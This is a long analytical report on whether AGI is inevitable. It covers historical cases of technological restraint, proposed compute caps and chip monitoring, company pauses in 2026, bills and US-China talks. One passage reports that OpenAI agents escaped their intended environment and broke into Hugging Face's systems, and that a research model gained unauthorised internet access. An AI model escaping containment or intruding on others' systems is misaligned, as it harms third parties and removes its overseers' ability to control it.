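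Opponents of geoengineering at first kept it largely out of scientific journals, and until 2006 a taboo limited the literature to one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Opponents then targeted outdoor experiments. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and government funding agencies, which tend to follow their advice, rarely pay for research on it. Campaigners have stopped some of the experiments that did get funding. Researchers at Harvard planned to launch a balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in 2021. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Promise of Geoengineering* recounts how environmental groups, Greta Thunberg, the Saami Council and the board of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pressed them to cancel. The researchers formally gave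 up in 2024. The same year, officials in Alameda, California, shut down an experiment that would have sprayed sea salt over San Francisco Bay to brighten clouds. Governments seem unwilling to proceed until the risks have been measured well, which nobody can do without such experiments.

The estimated trillions in benefits from geoengineering overstate how tempting it was to any one country, because they would be spread across the whole world. AI Impacts thinks a single large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, about 0.03 per cent of the American economy. A government might easily decide that this was not worth the trouble, particularly if it doubted the estimate. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) argues that the frameworks needed to weigh ecological, economic and international security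 against one another are lacking. The restraint may not last. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that some scientists, environmentalists, officials and business leaders now want tests.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a more convincing case, because several countries already had it and turned away from it. In the United States, local protests led to the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964. The movement that grew out of such protests never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a reactor was half built. According to AI Impacts, reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the country started building a reactor that was ever finished.

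In Germany, a local campaign against a nuclear plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement that helped to create the Green Party. A coalition that included the Greens decided to phase out nuclear power slowly, but Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, her government decided to phase it out after all, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. France began a huge building programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

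AI Impacts estimates that the United States loses tens of billions of dollars a year by not building more nuclear reactors, as well as 2,000 lives a year if the reactors would have replaced gas, or 20,000 if they would have replaced coal. The dollar estimate assumes that Americans could build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans do, at a quarter of the American cost. Using such reactors instead of coal for a fifth of the country's electricity would save $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year. Using them instead of natural gas would save hardly anything. For Germany, AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half the country's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while reducing the costs of waste and accident risk by only $0.2 billion.

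### Vaccine challenge trials

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, instead of waiting for some to catch it. The method has an ugly history. Between 1954 and 1971, researchers ran hepatitis trials on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. After this and other scandals, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which set up institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people.

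About 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials. Researchers ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials starting in July 2020 would have saved two months. It spreads the pandemic's total harm to the United States evenly over 25 months and concludes that two months were worth $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. Its other method, which compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, gives about 20,000 lives.

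The review boards had little reason to hurry, because people would blame them if a volunteer died in a trial they had approved, but hardly anyone would thank them for a vaccine that arrived early.

Some doctors doubt that challenge trials offered much benefit. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes Kirsten Lyke, an infectious disease specialist, who noted that American researchers were able to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a more favourable study, which estimated that challenge trials could save one to eight months. The boards slowed one way of testing vaccines, but the vaccines still arrived within a year.

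### Who would have made the money

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts says its biggest doubt about all three cases is who could have captured the value. A power company cannot charge people for the cleaner air they breathe when a reactor replaces a coal plant. Pfizer might have sold few extra doses by starting two months earlier. The second premise of the argument for inevitability concerns technologies that are profitable for whoever builds them, so a technology that mainly benefits others is a weak counterexample.

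The nuclear case shows how restraint can become stronger over time, which Bostrom's completion conjecture leaves out. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction, because builders learned from experience. Once they built fewer plants, they learned less, and the high costs became a further reason not to build.

### Maas's survey

Matthijs Maas, the researcher who wrote about Cahokia and the Khitan, has collected far more cases in less detail. Maas has a preliminary list of about 160 candidates, and distinguishes restraint that one party chose alone, restraint that several parties coordinated, and restraint that outsiders imposed. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas also groups long delays by their apparent cause:

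| Cause of delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | Weavers worked for 5,000 years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733 |
| Uncertainty about the law | The English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
| Local taste | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| Government policy | The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms |
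| Political infighting | Rivalries delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Money and hardware went to other kinds of AI and may have held back neural networks |

Maas separately lists technologies that people considered and deliberately dropped. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

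Many of these cases don't show that anyone turned down something valuable. Early electric cars had heavy batteries and a short range, which probably mattered more than ideas about masculinity. Teller's bomb had no obvious military use that smaller bombs could not serve. Maas also includes Project West Ford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off hundreds of millions of copper needles in orbit. The needles went up in 1963 and reflected signals successfully, but communications satellites were better.

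Maas reasonably answers that people are too quick to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. People also remember the failures of arms control better than the weapons that were never built. Some restraint does seem to have come from real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. But it is unknown how many of the 160 cases would hold up under close examination, and most of those Maas describes involve only one or two countries.

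### The rule about substitutes and speed

Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs little more, as coal, gas and hydroelectric power did when countries rejected nuclear power. They also make an exception for technologies whose advantage comes slowly, such as human cloning. They expect prevention to fail when nothing else can provide the same quick and overwhelming advantage, and their main example is nuclear weapons.

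*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites the Catholic monarchs who censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but failed to contain Protestantism. It also cites Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers but did not meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. However, Britain was trying to keep a profitable technology to itself while other countries did everything they could to get it, which is much harder than keeping an agreement that all sides want.

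Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that the rule is unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. The objection is fair, since people could use the rule this way, but they can avoid the problem by asking how large the advantage looked before anyone knew the outcome.

Drago's other objection, that people can create substitutes on purpose, is more damaging. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but it became competitive because governments and investors supported it anyway. Similarly, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) notes that unleaded petrol was less competitive than leaded petrol at first and later overtook it. So the lack of a good substitute today does not prove that restraint will fail.

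### Five technologies compared

The table applies the rule to five technologies, with nuclear weapons split into two cases. It also includes whether others could detect a violation, which the rule omits.

| Technology | Expected advantage | Speed | Substitutes | Could others detect a violation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Decades | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment | With difficulty | No confirmed birth |
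| Recombinant DNA | Large | Years | Few | Usually, since scientists publish | Short pause, then limits |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Immediate in war | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | With difficulty | The US stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
| The first nuclear weapons | Overwhelming | Immediate | None | Not in wartime | The US built them |
| Nuclear weapons in further states | Large | Immediate | A nuclear-armed ally | Often | Most interested states abstained |
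| Strong encryption | Large | Immediate | None as good | Hardly ever | Restrictions collapsed |

Human cloning fits the rule. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. *'A real mystery'* (Greely, 2020) notes that by 2020 scientists had known for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos, and that many countries had never banned making a cloned baby. A proposed United Nations treaty failed in 2003 because some countries insisted that it also cover cloning for research (Tauer, 2004, *International Policy Failures*). The UN adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. A report from the UN's university called reproductive cloning inevitable when only about 50 member states had laws against it, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. No case has been confirmed since. Because the law leaves so many gaps, a better explanation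 than legal bans is that few people want a clone and most find the idea repellent.

Restraint looks less likely to last for gene-edited babies, because some parents have a stronger reason to want them. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first such births in 2018 and went to prison. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in embryos and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

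Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, had far more obvious uses. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that might be dangerous, and they did. Seven months later, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. This case also fits the rule, since people delayed a valuable technology and limited its use but did not give it up.

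Biological weapons are harder to explain. The United States ended its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles. The treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972, after American and Soviet negotiators deleted the on-site inspections that Britain wanted. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year. In October 1989 the director of one facility defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

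Both superpowers had nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones, and the Soviet bombers and bomblets could not have reached the United States outside Alaska. Under the rule, both countries should have found it easy to give up biological weapons. The United States did, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty for at least 17 years, during which nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories.

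### What the nuclear record shows

Nuclear weapons best support Barnett and colleagues' rule if the question is whether anyone would build them. But nobody had tried to stop the first bomb, which the United States built in secret during World War II, fearing that Germany would build one first. The first serious attempt at a worldwide ban was the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have let the United States keep its weapons until international controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected it. Drawing on a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

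The later record shows much more restraint. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two thirds of the countries that considered nuclear weapons did without them. South Africa built several bombs and then dismantled them. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) concludes that no single theory explains such choices.

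One explanation that fits the rule is that, for many countries, an alliance with the United States was a good enough substitute for nuclear weapons. Another is that countries could be caught trying to build them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and makes sanctions more costly. Both explanations are probably right for some countries.

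None of this disarmed the countries that already had the bomb. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states with about 12,187 warheads. It also describes the non-proliferation regime as weakening, and this kind of restraint has to be continually maintained.

By contrast, the American government largely failed to hold back strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. In the 1990s it treated encryption software as a munition that people could not export freely, investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years without charging him, and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within about five years. Encryption was useful and hard to replace, as the rule requires, but anyone could also copy the software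 over the internet at almost no cost and run it on a home computer. That would have made even a much less valuable program hard to suppress.

The rule about substitutes and speed fits the cases fairly well, but ease of detection explains several of them at least as well. It helps explain why the Soviet Union could cheat on biological weapons while most states that considered nuclear weapons held back. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations cleanly.

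### Delay, limits and lasting abstention

Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from treating delay, restriction and abstention as the same result. The pause in recombinant DNA research and the extra months of vaccine testing were delays. The safety rules after Asilomar restricted how people could use a technology they kept developing. Human cloning has been a case of abstention for nearly three decades.

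Only a technology that everyone in the world has chosen not to build would contradict the claim that someone will eventually build whatever is possible and profitable. Cloning is the clearest example, but it was never very profitable. Italy has rejected nuclear power since 1990, but it can import electricity from France, and reactors exist all over the world. A delay contradicts only claims that include a date, but delays can be long. The United States, for example, went 35 years without starting a new reactor.

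### What AGI has in common with these technologies

AGI resembles nuclear technology in needing large facilities that only a few organisations can afford. Proposals to restrain AI, such as the one in *The Closing Window* (2026), therefore rely on tracking chips and monitoring data centres. AGI also shares two conditions that helped to restrain nuclear power, since some of the worst harms would fall on people other than the developers and much of the public is wary.

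In other ways AGI is more like the technologies that nobody managed to hold back. Companies expect to keep much of its value for themselves, which they could not do with cleaner air. Maas observes that people have often abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop and gave developers nothing to sell along the way, or that a single institution controlled, and neither is true of AI. A taboo like the one on geoengineering papers would come too late for a field with so many researchers. Once a developer has trained a model, others can copy it as easily as encryption software, although running it may take expensive hardware. AI Impacts adds that outsiders may find it hard to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

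Partial success may also be worth less with AGI than with nuclear weapons. Ten nuclear-armed states are better than 31, but if a single AGI system could endanger everyone, as AI Impacts fears, a ban that stopped only two thirds of the interested countries would fail.

By Barnett and colleagues' rule, the outcome depends largely on whether less general AI is a good enough substitute. They argue that it is not, because a tool still needs a person to use it. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms. But according to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, narrow systems for work such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud would remain available and useful under a ban on the most capable systems. Narrow AI is therefore likely to substitute well for AGI in many uses but poorly in replacing whole workforces, which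 many investors hope AGI will do.

History offers little guidance on what happens if governments agree that a technology is overwhelmingly powerful and too dangerous, and try to stop it before anyone has it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* acknowledges that few if any earlier technologies could have raised economic output tenfold, so there is hardly any record of attempts to regulate one. It concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but that there is no compelling reason to be confident that it could do so for several decades.

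## Whether AGI development could be stopped today

The last premise of the argument for inevitability is that no one can enforce a stop. People use "stop" to mean three things. A delay makes AGI arrive later. A conditional halt forbids certain work until developers meet a stated condition, such as showing that a system is safe. A permanent ban forbids the work whatever developers show. A delay is much easier to achieve than the other two, and most of the evidence about what governments could enforce is about delay.

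### Grace's case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts thought that people who feared AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. She pointed out that some of them had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade companies and governments to hold back. She doubted that persuading them was much harder than designing a safe superintelligence.

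Grace uses "slowing down" broadly, to include a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers from riskier to safer work, and a halt to some kinds of research until there is good reason to think them safe. None of this requires a world government. Researchers could agree in advance on when to pause, chip makers could refuse some customers, and countries with similar worries could pass similar laws without a treaty. Grace observes that almost everyone avoids eating sand without anyone enforcing it. Leaders who believed that AGI would probably kill them would likewise have little reason to build it, but this argument applies only to leaders who think the danger is that large.

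Grace also argues that limited obstacles can still be useful, such as a rule that misses some projects. Even a one-year delay would give safety researchers more time, and politics can change a lot in a year. Regulators would not need to understand AI very well to slow its development, since badly designed rules often slow down industries.

Grace also lists several arguments against slowing down now, without settling them. Safety research may be more useful when the AI it studies is more advanced, so it might be better to save any slowdown for later. And if companies kept buying chips during a halt in training, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended.

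Grace only tentatively favoured slowing AI soon, and wrote that people "probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever". In her essay, she therefore disputes that AGI's timing is beyond anyone's control, but not that it will come eventually.

### The limits that Aguirre proposes

Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI, at least until people know how to control it. His plan, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, starts with limits on computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic.

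| | Developers must report above | Nobody may exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing behind a model's output, including training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Speed at which a system runs | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The limit on speed exists because a company can get more out of a finished model by running it faster or letting it work on a problem for longer, which a limit on training alone would not prevent.

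By Aguirre's rough figures, 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth about $5 million, can run a model at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It would therefore take about 10,000 of them, worth $500 million, to reach the maximum speed. At that speed they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 10 million seconds, or about four months. (Real training runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

In 2025 this was more computing than anyone had used to train a model, so the limit left companies some room to grow. It probably no longer does. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, and $500 million of chips is small by comparison. Companies would presumably fight a limit harder if they had already exceeded it.

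Aguirre means these limits mainly to block superintelligence, and he admits they are unlikely to prevent AGI unless governments set them quite low. To prevent AGI, he relies first on liability law. Anyone who built a system that was highly autonomous, general and capable would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Systems that lacked one of the three properties could be exempt from these stricter rules. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could control it, while governments set up agencies to license advanced systems. The halt would be conditional, because he accepts that people might later decide to build an AGI they could control.

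### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Governments can control computing more easily than software because chips are hard to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of them, and a handful of companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the hardware. A few governments acting together could count almost every new AI chip as it left the factory.

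The data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A data centre that size needs power lines and cooling equipment, and the local electricity company has to know about it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports a suggestion by Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, that governments could slow AI by limiting data centres' access to electricity and water.

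Aguirre would also build controls into the chips. Each chip already holds a secret key for signing messages, which can be used to check where the chip is. A monitoring station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Several stations can narrow down its location.

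A chip could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would prevent its owner from combining many small clusters into a large one. Or it could require a new licence after a certain amount of computation, so that a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence. If several governments shared the power to issue licences, no single country could shut down another's computers.

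Aguirre says that current chips have the hardware for a first version of this. The weak point is chips that a government already owns and might tamper with. Phone makers can lock stolen phones remotely, but a government with a national laboratory is better equipped than a thief to break such a lock, so rival states would probably want inspectors as well.

### How a fixed limit loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, while the price of hardware for a given performance fell by about 30 per cent a year. If both trends held for frontier models, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would weaken like this:

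| Years after the limit begins | What a model at the limit would have needed originally | Limit needed to keep models at the original level | Cost of a training run that originally cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1 billion |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $280 million |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.7 million |

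After five years, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed nearly 100 times as much computing at the start. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Aguirre now asks only for a report. They would also have far more developers to monitor, because many universities and small companies could afford a $1.7 million training run.

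The rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of five to 14 months. Under a fixed limit on computing, training would become about 20 times as efficient over five years at the slow end of that range and 4,000 times as efficient at the fast end. Progress could speed up because AI models now do a growing share of AI research, or slow down because a limit would leave researchers with less computing for experiments.

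All these figures concern training. The cost of running a finished model is falling too, which mainly lets more people use it. This drop also weakens the limit on speed, because a system can do more with each operation.

A fixed limit might therefore delay AGI by some years, but not indefinitely. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient training. Such research can be done in an ordinary office, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a data centre.

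### Open-weight models and rented chips

The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. Once a developer has published one, no government can recall it, and other developers can build on it. Aguirre (2024) notes in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that this can take considerably less computing than training a model from scratch. A regulator can count the computing used to train the original model towards the limit, but that helps only if developers disclose which model they started from.

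If a halt at the frontier did not bind open-weight developers, they would catch up within months and could then go further. Even if it did bind them, their models could still spread everything the leaders had achieved before the halt.

Companies can also avoid chip controls by renting computing power in another country. Chinese developers used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly closes this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires an American licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

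*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If this is right, controlling chips can greatly slow even a capable and determined company, but not stop it. Unlike an agreement to halt AGI, the rule is meant to hold back one side in the race. It also gives China a stronger reason to make its own advanced chips, after which American licences would matter much less.

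### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies and their employees began to ask for a way to slow down together. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The statement acknowledges that they do not yet exist, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

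*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could have been.

OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice. In August it suspended parts of its frontier development for two weeks after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much ...". OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September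 to 1 October.

These pauses show that a leading company can halt its most important work at short notice, but they are weak evidence about competitive pressure, because two weeks is too short for many customers to leave. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, soon after the first pause.

In 2022 Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI companies would be enough for "a decent slow-down". The events of September partly tested this, and the result so far is disappointing. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored above the previous record on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Much of the work on those models was probably done before September, so it is too early to say that the promises had no effect.

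Matthew Barnett, one of the determinists from Mechanize, has a different explanation for why companies race. In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), he argues that an AI company would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so a company that was worried enough would slow down. On this view, companies move fast because they think the risk is worth taking. That fits some companies, but it does not easily explain why those that say they want to slow down keep asking their rivals to slow down too.

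### Bills, statements and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement is one sentence long and includes no technical limit or means of enforcement.

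The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

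*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, because it defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If AGI has already arrived, the bill would outlaw products now on sale. It would also give a new department the job of supervising the destruction of illegal systems. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would prohibit systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions.

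Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, although several employees of leading AI companies support it.

The public favours restraint more than Congress does. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on this subject, but Gallup found something similar earlier that year, when 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. These answers show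 that a politician could support a slowdown without offending most voters, but not that many people would change their vote over it.

### What governments have agreed so far

The American government opposes a general slowdown. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The next day Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI or to create new global bodies to constrain it (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain, by contrast, plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

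The United States and China have nevertheless started to talk. Within days of Trump's speech, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these agreements limits what either country may develop.

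Wider negotiations can take many years. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported that experts have two years to write the rules, and that governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. Those talks were about weapons rather than AGI, and the United States and China could reach an agreement between themselves much faster if they wanted to. But a limit on computing that took 15 years to negotiate would be useless by the time it came into force.

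### Proposals for a larger agreement

Amodei describes several possible agreements with rival governments, in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares it to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. The hardest would be a pause in which countries substantially limited all AI progress.

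Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Sharpe thinks a pause is not yet feasible, and suggests that governments agree now on which warning signs would trigger one.

The main proposals differ in how long they would hold AI back:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Kind of stop |
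|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | How fast AI can improve itself | Delay |
| Verified slowdown | How fast companies approach superintelligence | Delay |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until scientists and the public accept it | Conditional halt |
| Aguirre's plan | Computing above set limits, and AGI that nobody can control | Conditional halt |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Advanced AI until rules exist, and AI that matches humans | Conditional halt, then permanent ban |

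### Cheating and falling behind

Any of these agreements would have to deal with cheating. A country could hide a data centre, and hiding one becomes easier as training gets cheaper. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a project that needs $1 billion of computing, but very little chance of finding one that needs $2 million. Verification would therefore work best in the first few years.

Aguirre concedes that efforts to prevent major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. His plan requires the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, that it does not want superintelligence. Verification would then assure each that the other was keeping its word. Such an agreement could restrain countries that race only because they fear each other, but it could do little about a government determined to win.

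A country that slowed down early without an agreement could make the later race more dangerous. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI risk, raises this problem in a comment on Sharpe's essay. If the United States were 12 months ahead of China and paused alone for nine months, it would have only three months' lead left when AGI was close, which is when it would most need time for safety work.

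Another commenter, Larks, replies that China might pause too, or might slow down anyway because it had been copying American models. Shulman accepts that copying has some effect but still expects the gap to close. His objection is strong against a long American pause with no agreement, but it does not apply to a pause that both countries observe. Shulman believes that both governments have the power to stop their own companies if they take the danger seriously enough.

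### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A system that can switch off data centres gives whoever runs it a lot of power. Aguirre admits that his limits would look much like nationalising computing power within a country, although he considers this safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. Amodei's plan to let leading companies coordinate raises a similar worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under an exemption from antitrust law. Such rules could easily protect the companies that wrote them from new competitors.

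The remaining objection is that people would lose what AGI could have given them. Grace takes this seriously, since someone who expects AGI to cure ageing may see a long delay as a death sentence. She replies that narrower systems could provide much of the medical progress, and Casar says that his bill would leave many AI systems alone for the same reason. How much people would lose depends on how much of the benefit requires AGI and how long the stop lasts. People who lived through a two-year delay would mostly get the benefits late, but under a permanent ban nobody would ever get the ones that only AGI could provide.

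## How belief in inevitability affects what gets built

Whether anyone can stop AGI depends partly on whether powerful people think they can. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and the two men co-founded OpenAI later that year. The belief that nobody could prevent AI was therefore one reason for starting a company that now leads its development.

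### How a prediction can fulfil itself

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, also described the self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, retells the standard example. If customers believe that their bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. In the case of AGI, the loop would run like this:

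1. Leaders of AI companies say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does.
2. Investors and governments pay for its development so as not to be last.
3. Rivals see the spending and increase their own.
4. The money produces better models, which make the prediction look more credible.

Belief that AGI is inevitable can bring it sooner, but only if AGI is physically possible. A bank can fail just because people expect it to, whereas no amount of belief would have produced a perpetual motion machine.

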